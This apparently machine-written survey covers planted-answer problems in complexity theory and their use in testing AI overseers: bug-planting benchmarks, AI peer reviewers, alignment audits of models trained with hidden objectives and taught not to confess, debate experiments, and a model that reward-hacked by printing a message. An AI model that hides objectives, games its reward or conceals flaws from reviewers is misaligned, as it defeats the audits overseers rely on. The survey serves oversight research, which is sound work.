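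Generating the planted graphs is also harder than detecting them, because the sampler needs suitable labels as advice. Mao proves that such labels exist, but whether they can be found in polynomial time remains open. Mao developed the construction and the rank argument in discussions with GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 helped reduce the running time.

### An example without a code

Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, studied the standard statistical task of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains unusually many data points. In their simplest planted distribution in $n$ dimensions, a fraction $1/\sqrt n$ of the samples are exactly at the origin. With 10,000 dimensions and 921 samples, about nine samples are at the origin, while null data have none there. These points are easy to spot, yet the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to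 degree about $\sqrt n/\log n$.

The test still works if every point moves slightly or if null samples replace a constant fraction of the data. In the null distribution, each sample is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random number. Its coordinates are therefore not independent, so the example does not refute Hopkins's conjecture. The task is natural, but Jia and Vijayaraghavan chose the distributions so that low-degree polynomials would fail.

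### Where a small advantage provably means something

In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), Hsieh, Kane and colleagues proved that a small advantage rules out every test for noisy bit strings when the order of the bits does not matter. In that case, which the American Institute of Mathematics workshop had considered, only the number of 1s can carry information. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) independently derives a similar result.

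Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, proved a counterpart for sparse random graphs with a hidden pattern of added edges. If the graph's average degree is at most 1 and the advantage is small for polynomials of degree well above $\log n$, noise makes the pattern undetectable. When the average degree is above 1, their result also requires the pattern to have small treewidth, and they give an example where the conclusion fails without such a restriction.

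Both theorems conclude that detection is impossible even with unlimited time, so they cannot apply inside a statistical-computational gap, where exhaustive search succeeds. For Gaussian matrices, Hsieh and colleagues proved a weaker result that does apply there, which is that the signed count of any one fixed connected pattern fails to detect the signal. In a million-dimensional spiked Wigner matrix whose planted direction has 251 nonzero entries, exhaustive search needs a signal strength of about 16 and known fast algorithms need about 251, ignoring logarithmic factors. A strength of 63 therefore lies in the gap. The theorem rules out counting triangles at that strength, for example, but it does not cover spectral methods, which correspond to patterns with about $\log n$ vertices.

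### Do the main thresholds survive?

Researchers who rely on the low-degree method can reply that most of the counterexamples were designed as counterexamples, while the predicted thresholds for planted clique and sparse PCA still stand. Chen and Li list many problems for which the predictions have held, and *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) still treats the conjecture as a useful heuristic for natural problems. None of the algorithms above suggests a way to find smaller cliques.

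Researchers had studied the problem with hidden $\pm1$ coordinates for reasons other than finding a counterexample. They believed that about $n^2$ samples were necessary, partly because of low-degree and SoS bounds. Their prediction was wrong for the exact problem, but it may be right once there is noise.

The planted clique problem is exact in this sense. A clique of 200 vertices has 19,900 edges, and resampling 1% of all pairs removes about 100 of them, so the result is no longer a clique. Zadik and colleagues point out that Hopkins's conjecture would therefore have supported only the hardness of finding a dense group of vertices, even if it had been true. This is less of a problem for sparse PCA, because adding Gaussian noise only slightly weakens its signal.

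The reply therefore holds for the thresholds but not for the general argument behind them. Buhai and colleagues consider decades of failed attempts to solve planted clique to be perhaps as strong as any other evidence that it is hard. A new problem has no such record, so they urge caution when cryptographers use a low-degree calculation alone to argue that one is hard. Wein suggests that when exact methods such as Gaussian elimination beat the low-degree threshold, the threshold still marks what *robust* algorithms can do, which may matter more in practice.

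### Hardness assumptions that fell in 2026

Decades of failed attempts can mislead too. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis in 1999, and it stood until OpenAI's refutation in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm takes time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

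for any fixed clause length, apart from polynomial factors.

The algorithm works on every formula, including random ones. It can refute null formulas with a constant number of clauses per variable and solve planted ones, so any conjecture that either task takes $2^{\Omega(n)}$ time is now false. However, it divides the exponent by only about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, which is less than $\log n$. SoS needs degree proportional to $n$ to refute such formulas, and the rule relating degree to running time ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new running time is therefore consistent with the prediction.

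The algorithm also does not help with denser formulas. With $n^{1.1}$ clauses, Raghavendra and colleagues' method already refutes random 3-SAT in time exponential in about $n^{0.8}$, which is much faster than this algorithm for large $n$.

In the second result, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind the encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These standards use structured forms of learning with errors, a planted problem in which noisy equations hide a secret. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the algorithm beats earlier methods only in theory. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that using it to break the encryption in use would take at least about $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Known attacks are much faster, but still far too slow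 to break the encryption in practice.

The group expects improvements, and Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The result is also some reason for caution about planted problems whose hardness depends on lattices, such as the noisy version of the hidden-direction problem. But as of early December 2026, neither the lattice algorithm nor the SAT algorithm settles whether an ordinary computer can find small planted cliques, solve sparse PCA below its computational threshold or refute sparse random formulas in polynomial time.

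## Building oversight tasks with planted answers

Anyone who relies on one AI system to check another's work needs to know how often the checker is right. People can compare its verdicts with their own when they can do the work themselves. But if a program is too large for them to review, they cannot tell whether a checker that reports no flaws was thorough or careless. Researchers call the supervision of work that is beyond people's own abilities *scalable oversight*. Planting an answer helps because whoever hid it can grade a search for it, even if they could not have found it themselves.

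### The recipe

Planted oversight tasks take many forms, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the answer, such as a satisfying assignment, a bug or a secret habit.
2. Generate the task around it, with enough variety that nobody can look the answer up.
3. Withhold the answer from the system under test.
4. Mix in cases with nothing planted, to count false alarms.
5. Grade the output using what the planter knows.

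The code experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, planted bugs in correct solutions to 974 short programming problems. Each altered copy had a single change, such as a swapped comparison or an index shifted by one. The experimenters kept a copy only if it failed a hidden test that the original passed, which left 7,358 real bugs. Half the programs in the test are buggy and half are correct. The model either calls a program correct or submits an input that makes it fail.

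The correct programs matter because a model that called every program buggy would catch every bug. Before training, a small model recognised 62% of the buggy programs and 71% of the correct ones. At those rates, when half the programs have bugs, about two thirds of the programs it flags are buggy. If only one program in 20 had a bug, about nine in ten of the programs it flagged would be correct.

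When a task has many right answers, the grader should check the submitted answer instead of comparing it with the planted one. A null 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses has about 5 trillion satisfying assignments on average, so a solver that succeeds on a planted formula of that size will almost never return the planted assignment. The grader only needs to check that the submitted assignment satisfies every clause. In the code experiment, the grader runs the submitted input through both versions of the program and accepts it if the original runs normally and the changed version gives a different result, crashes or times out.

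The scoring rule also affects how often a model guesses. In the same experiment, the model gets 0.3 points for calling any program correct, even a buggy one, and $r$ points for an input that exposes a bug. Submitting an input therefore raises the model's expected score only if the input's chance of exposing a bug is above $0.3/r$.

### A hard problem that is easy at test size

A task built on a hard planted problem is not necessarily hard itself. Suppose the task is to find a planted clique of $k = 25$ vertices in a graph with $n = 1{,}000$. This size is between $2\log_2 n \approx 20$ and $\sqrt n \approx 32$, in the range usually described as hard. The largest clique that arises by chance has about 15 vertices, so the planted one is almost certainly unique.

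A simple program finds it anyway. A random set of four vertices lies inside the clique with probability

$$\binom{25}{4}\Big/\binom{1000}{4} = \frac{12{,}650}{41{,}417{,}124{,}750} \approx 3\times10^{-7}.$$

A random set of four vertices lies inside the planted clique about 3 times in 10 million, so a few million tries will probably include such a set. The program can discard most tries at once, because only one random set in 64 is a clique. If all four vertices are in the planted clique, their common neighbours are the other 21 members and about 61 outsiders. Among these vertices, a member has on average about 10 more neighbours than an outsider, a gap of more than two standard deviations, so the program can quickly pick out the rest of the clique. This is the seed-set search for planted cliques, with four seeds. Even a complete search is feasible, since a null graph of this size contains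 only about 280 billion cliques of all sizes.

This doesn't contradict the planted clique conjecture, which is about large $n$. *Hard Optimization Problems have Soft Edges* (2022) makes the related point that in graphs of practical size, few clique sizes lie between the largest chance cliques and $\sqrt n$. Much larger graphs would restore the difficulty. With a million vertices and a clique of 100, a random set of four vertices lies in the clique about once in $10^{16}$ tries, and finding such a set would still not be enough. But the 1,000-vertex graph already has about half a million pairs of vertices, and this one has 500 billion, far too many to put in a prompt.

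A language model working without tools might well fail on the smaller graph, but probably because the computation is long rather than because of any statistical-computational gap. A designer who needs a hard task should estimate how much computation the best known attack would take at the actual size, as cryptographers do when they publish challenges for Goldreich's generator.

### Generated puzzles

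Generated puzzles for language models are the most direct use of planted answers. *BeyondBench* (2025), for example, includes SAT formulas with planted satisfying assignments. Unless the generator of such formulas balances the clauses, literals that agree with the planted assignment appear more often than their negations, which leaks information about the answer.

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from a SAT solver instead of planting them. The researchers sampled formulas, used the solver to check which had solutions, and had a language model turn each formula into a story, such as one about which musicians perform jazz or rock. The model under test must decide whether all the conditions in the story can hold together. The solver lets the benchmark include puzzles with no solution, which planting cannot supply. This approach works because the 2,100 puzzles are small,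 with about 36 variables and 21 clauses on average.

Grading only the yes-or-no answer would have overstated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance. The model correctly called 83% of the satisfiable puzzles satisfiable, but its explanations contained a valid assignment for only 46%. Another language model extracted the assignments and checked them clause by clause, and its results matched human judgments in 93 of 100 sampled cases.

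The best model in 2025, o4-mini, answered 89.4% of all puzzles correctly but only 65% of the longest unsatisfiable ones, where guessing would score 50%. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92% overall and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93% on a test set of 525 of these puzzles (Sun and Meel, 2026, *SAT-RL*). Sun and Meel also trained a much smaller model to translate puzzles into logic and call a solver, and it scored 97.2%.

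In that training, part of the reward came from a program that checked whether the model's translation was equivalent to the known formula. When Sun and Meel removed this part, the model's accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it sometimes earned the reward for using a solver by writing a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 puzzle generators, each with a program that checks answers. Settings such as the number of vertices in a graph control the difficulty, and a model can get new puzzles every time, so it cannot memorise the answers. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 63.5% of the puzzles at the hard settings. Training on such puzzles also improved a small model's performance on other kinds of task. For example, training only on algorithmic puzzles raised its score on algebra puzzles from 24% to 53%. *TRON*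 (2026) extends the approach to reasoning about images, with 520 generators.

### Errors inserted into programs and papers

Critics are harder to grade than puzzle solvers because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real program. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. With planted errors and clean copies, researchers can count both the catches and the false alarms.

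*WitnessGym* (2026) inserted bugs into real Java projects, in code that the projects' own tests reach, and kept 1,300 cases in which running a program exposed the bug. The coding agent being tested receives a bug report and must write its own program that exposes the bug. Agents found this difficult even when they knew the pattern of the bug.

Other researchers have tried to make planted bugs look more natural. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learns to insert bugs from examples of real bug fixes in reverse. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) ask coding agents to add a feature and use the bugs the agents introduce by accident.

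Scientific papers usually have no test to run, so the planter's judgment matters more. *FLAWS* (2025) used two language models to generate about 13,000 errors for 623 papers, each meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted fewer errors, 357 in 30 papers, but also measured false alarms. Half the papers were from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a small change in a decimal to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. All the papers appeared after the tested models' knowledge cut-offs, so the models could not have memorised the correct versions.

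Each reviewer saw one clean copy of every paper and three altered copies, most with four errors. Three language models from different companies then voted on whether a review had found each error. All three agreed in 93.5% of cases, although a person checked these decisions for only one paper. The table compares Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several specialised AI reviewers, with two ways of prompting GPT-5.5.

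| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The last two columns show the share of a reviewer's complaints about clean copies that were clearly wrong. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found only 36.7% of the astrophysics errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

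Reviewers did not always use the evidence available to them. Claude Code, a coding agent, could download cited papers but never did in the astrophysics runs, and it found at most 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47%. Reading them gave Skepthical no advantage on machine learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature better than the astrophysics literature.

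Unlike a null graph, a clean copy of a real paper may contain mistakes that nobody planted, so Zubeldia and colleagues could not count every complaint about a clean copy as a false alarm. Language models checked the complaints about citations and general problems, and software helped check those about mathematics and numbers. Of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics, 30% were false for astrophysics papers and 67% were false for machine learning papers.

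*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this ambiguity by asking for a comparison. The researchers took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and used language models to add one methodological flaw to each, typically changing about 2% of the text. The model under test is given both versions and must choose the sounder one. It gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the versions in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs, excluding those that were too easy for a panel of models.

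Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single comparisons but scored only 43% under the stricter rule, because its choice often depended on which version came first. Models often identified the relevant problem but dismissed it as standard practice, or treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. They did worse when rating each proposal separately, as a real reviewer would. In a sample of 1,000 pairs rated this way, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in only 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

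Some of the apparent mistakes may be the planter's, because a flaw planted in an experiment may not be a real flaw, whereas a planted clique is always a clique. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's flaws are real and serious enough to matter. Among the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all failed, the figure was only 66%.

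### Hidden objectives in trained models

An *alignment audit* looks for unwanted aims or habits in an AI system. To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a particular hidden objective and ask people or AI agents who were not involved in the training to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward and conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. But each team can be tested only once with a given model, because afterwards it knows the answer.

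Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into a language model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways, which produced 56 models in total.

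Training may not produce the intended behaviour, so the researchers first confirmed that each model displayed its behaviour more often than the untrained model did. The auditing agent then questioned a model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a second language model to write many different text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. The continuations sometimes revealed what the model concealed in conversation. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped less, and some made the agent less successful by giving it false leads.

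The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had milder training against confession. Its success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. No tool raised the rate on that group by more than about two percentage points.

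We can learn little about false alarms from these rates, because every model had a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. The base model also had behaviours that nobody had planted, so a guess that the grader marked wrong might have described something real.

Smaller secrets are easier to grade. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that conceal a single fact, such as a codeword or the user's gender. Games can also provide a secret without special training. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports experiments with Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent through discussion. More capable models played both roles better, but detection improved faster than deception. The experiments used only this arrangement of players.

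### Debates about questions with known answers

In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer and a less capable judge, human or AI, decides who is right. It is meant to help with questions that the judge could not settle alone. Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Most of these answers are taken from existing sources rather than planted, but the experiments otherwise follow the same design. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, judges assessed a balanced set of true and false claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific sources.

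For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the debates corrected mistaken beliefs but did not make individual judges reliable. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

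Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, but that drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming and logic problems so that a computer could check the answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Further rounds of argument added little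 to the benefit of the critic's first statement.

Known answers can also show when a model is learning to fool its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model's judgments as the reward, and used the correct answers to track how often the judge was wrong. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its performance got worse. The judge remained reliable throughout training with a critic, and the model reached a higher accuracy.

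## Whether results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones

An AI reviewer that finds 75% of the bugs planted in a program may not find about 75% of the bugs that got there by accident. Most experiments with planted flaws are of practical interest only if the two rates are similar. Software engineers have used planted bugs to estimate how many accidental ones they find, and argued about whether this works, for half a century.

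### Error seeding

In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly adding bugs to programs to test the people who debug them. Radar surveillance systems already showed operators an artificial aircraft occasionally, which kept them alert and measured their performance. Weinberg conceded that artificial bugs resemble real bugs less closely than artificial aircraft on a radar screen resemble real aircraft.

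Two years later, Harlan Mills of IBM used seeded errors to estimate how many natural errors a program still contains. Suppose a tester seeds $t$ errors, and a reviewer who doesn't know about them finds $s$ errors, of which $c$ are seeded. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewer has found about the same share of each. The estimated number of natural errors is then

$$\frac{s\,t}{c} - t .$$

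If 20 errors are seeded and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural errors, $s$ is $15 + 30 = 45$. The formula gives $60 - 20 = 40$ natural errors, of which 10 remain to be found.

With only 20 seeded errors, finding 15 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 51% to 91% at 95% confidence, so the program could have between 33 and 59 natural errors. Seeding more errors narrows that range, but it doesn't correct the bias if natural errors are harder to find than seeded ones. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the natural errors, the true total is 75 and 45 remain undetected.

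*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, casts doubt on the assumption that all errors are equally easy to find. Errors that are hard to find rarely appear among those discovered, so the formula in effect estimates only the number of easier ones. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of lecture notes by Cameron (2013), draws conclusions about actual faults from seeded ones only on the assumption that the seeded faults are representative.

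The 1977 report also describes a variant, proposed by M. Hyman, that needs no planting. Two people search independently, and the first person's finds take the place of the seeded errors. If the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 25 and the two lists share 5, the second person found a quarter of the first person's errors, which suggests a total of 100. Nobody has to imitate a natural error, but errors that are hard for both people to find still go uncounted, which makes the estimate too low. If the two people search in different ways, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

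### Equal ease and indistinguishability

Quiet planting, where no test can tell a planted instance from a null one, suggests a stricter condition, that no test can tell a program with a planted flaw from a program with a natural one, even with the flaw marked in both. If this held, no reviewer could find one kind noticeably more often than the other, because we could use that difference as a test. For example, if a reviewer catches 75% of planted flaws and 40% of natural ones, we could guess "planted" whenever the reviewer finds the marked flaw. The two error probabilities would be 25% and 40%, which sum to 0.65, while those of a test that ignores the data sum to 1.

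Mathematicians can prove that planting is quiet for random XOR systems with few enough equations, because they have an exact description of the null distribution. Nobody has such a description of the bugs programmers write, so planted and natural bugs have to be compared by experiment.

Requiring planted flaws to be as easy to find as natural ones is also weaker than requiring the two to be indistinguishable. Odd indentation might mark a bug as planted, but it doesn't make the bug easier to find if the reviewer ignores indentation. Whether planted bugs meet the weaker requirement depends on the reviewer, so the same bugs could be a fair test for people and a misleading one for a language model.

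### Mutants and real faults

Software researchers have studied this question mostly with *test suites*, collections of inputs with known correct results. They measure a suite's thoroughness by making many *mutants* of a program, each with one small automatic change such as a deleted statement or a swapped operator, and counting how many the suite detects.

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with 38 real faults in a European Space Agency program. Random test suites detected the two at similar rates. The paper also examined seven small programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand that were meant to be realistic. These faults were harder to detect than the real ones, although they were in different programs. Planted faults can therefore make a checker look worse than it is, as well as better.

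Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added a test that exposed it. For 73% of the faults, the added test also detected at least one mutant that the suite had missed. Another 32 faults would require better mutation rules, such as one that imitates calling the wrong one of two similar library functions. For the remaining 63 faults, about 17% of the total, they could see no suitable rule.

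In a separate experiment with automatically generated test suites, Just and colleagues found that the suites detecting more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program each suite ran. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that larger suites detect more of both. They found only a weak correlation among suites of the same size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the others added noise to the score.

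But the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Mutants can thus help a tester improve a suite even when the mutation score is a poor estimate of the share of real faults the suite detects, which is the quantity the error-seeding formula requires.

### AI reviewers on planted and natural errors

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared natural and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, written in circuit-description code. The natural bugs were mistakes by code-writing language models, and the planted bugs were mutations. Twelve language models reviewed each design with a natural bug, with a planted bug and with neither. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%). They rejected correct designs about equally often in the natural-bug and planted-bug parts of the experiment.

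Both catch rates were above 94%, but anyone who relied on the mutants would have underestimated the share of missed bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they change a single visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is part of code it generated to look right.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a much larger gap for *text-to-SQL*, in which a system answers questions by writing database queries. The paper studies a score used to decide whether to withhold an answer. When the experimenters planted errors in correct answers, the checks that relied on a language model's judgment led the system to withhold 70–90% of the altered answers. Using the score, the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced by itself. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct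 answers used as controls, so it was not much more likely to withhold a natural error than a correct answer.

Every AI peer reviewer tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also did worse on real mistakes in papers than on contradictions that a language model had planted.

In McAleese and colleagues' work on critics at OpenAI, planted bugs were harder to find than natural ones, at least for people. The contractors who planted the bugs were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were all ones that a person had already noticed, so they were easier than average. The faults that Just and colleagues took from developers' fixes have the same bias.

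McAleese and colleagues also trained their critic mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. Training may fail even when planted errors match natural ones more closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the artificial errors covered nearly all of the models' own mistakes, but training on the artificial errors did not teach the models to correct themselves.

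### Behaviours planted by training

Alignment auditors have few confirmed natural cases to practise on, so researchers compare ways of planting a behaviour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the planting method affected which tools were useful and how often the auditing agent succeeded.

Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. A researcher who tested only one kind of model could have recommended the wrong tools for the other.

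Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that a natural one might not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly finetuned models, including some trained on false facts about baking cakes. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model on the first few words of random web pages. The average difference revealed the subject of the finetuning, even though the pages were unrelated to it. When they added a multiple of this difference to the finetuned model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its finetuning data.

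An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from training on too many similar examples. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. An auditing tool that relies on such traces may therefore do much worse on a behaviour that emerged from broad, varied training.

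### Flaws that someone wants to hide

Error seeding assumes that natural flaws are accidents. If someone has placed a flaw where reviewers are unlikely to find it, the catch rate on randomly planted flaws does not predict their chance of catching it. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge (2010) analysed an extreme case in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*. A seller groups assets such as mortgages into pools and sells securities whose payments depend on how many assets in a pool default. Only the seller knows which assets are bad.

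Suppose, for simplicity, that each pool contains 100 mortgages and that its security pays nothing if more than 60 default. An ordinary mortgage defaults half the time, and a bad one always does. The security then pays nothing about 2% of the time if the pool has one bad mortgage, and about 12% of the time if it has ten. A seller can therefore make some securities much worse by concentrating the bad mortgages in certain pools, without adding any bad mortgages overall.

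The same mortgages can appear in several pools, so the concentration leaves a pattern. If we link each pool to its mortgages, the bad mortgages and the pools that hold too many of them form an unusually dense group, similar to the group of friends at the party. A buyer with unlimited computing time could search for this group, but Arora and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can detect it when it is faint enough. Under that assumption, securities that economists expect to reduce the cost of the seller's private information can increase it instead.

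David Zuckerman replied in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2011) that buyers need not detect the pattern if they can prevent it. He used expander graphs to design ways of forming the pools so that *any* placement of the bad assets changes the value of the securities only slightly. This approach helps only where buyers or regulators can insist that the seller use one of these designs, and it doesn't make the detection problem easier.

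An AI system that deliberately hid a flaw in its own code would be in the seller's position. A record of finding accidental bugs, planted or natural, would be weak evidence of the reviewer's chance of finding that flaw.

### Improving the estimate

One precaution is to plant flaws in several ways and report the results separately. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this for auditing tools because nobody knows which planted behaviours best resemble those of future models. Another option is to use flaws that arise by accident under arranged conditions, such as the bugs that coding agents introduce while adding a feature. In a review of tests for detecting false statements by language models, Belikova and Rykov (2026, *Mycelium*) place such elicited errors between natural and synthetic ones. They argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the test, so it may not carry over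 to errors of another origin.

A designer can also train a classifier to tell planted flaws from natural ones. If it succeeds on new cases, the planting has left a detectable sign that the designer can look for and remove. If it fails, a better classifier might still succeed. McAleese and colleagues ran a related check by training classifiers to recognise code in which someone had planted a bug. Small models did poorly at this, but larger ones did steadily better, so a planting method that passes the check today may fail it with a later model.

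Recognising tampering and finding the bug were also partly separate skills. The critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

A set of natural flaws set aside for testing gives a more direct measurement. If the reviewer in the seeding example finds 40 of 100 such flaws, its catch rate on flaws of that kind is probably between 30% and 50%. Since it found 30 natural errors in the program, this gives an estimated total of between 60 and 100, a wide range that still excludes the estimate of 40 from seeding alone.

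Natural cases need checking too. Mahmud found that six supposedly faulty designs were correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss. Even after checking, a test set of natural flaws probably overstates how well reviewers detect undiscovered ones, because it contains only flaws that somebody has already found.

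Where natural cases are scarce, estimating each kind of error separately can remove part of the bias. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in scientific papers, suggests using the catch rate for each kind to estimate how common that kind is. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of planted arithmetic errors and 10% of planted omissions, and has found nine natural arithmetic errors and six natural omissions. The separate estimates are 10 arithmetic errors and 60 omissions, for a total of 70. Pooling the results from equal numbers of planted errors of each kind would give a catch rate of 50% and an estimate of only 30.

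Planted and natural errors must still be equally easy to find within each kind. The method also requires the reviewer to catch at least one planted error of each kind, because otherwise the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate of how many natural errors of that kind remain. All the systems in that study missed the same seven planted errors.
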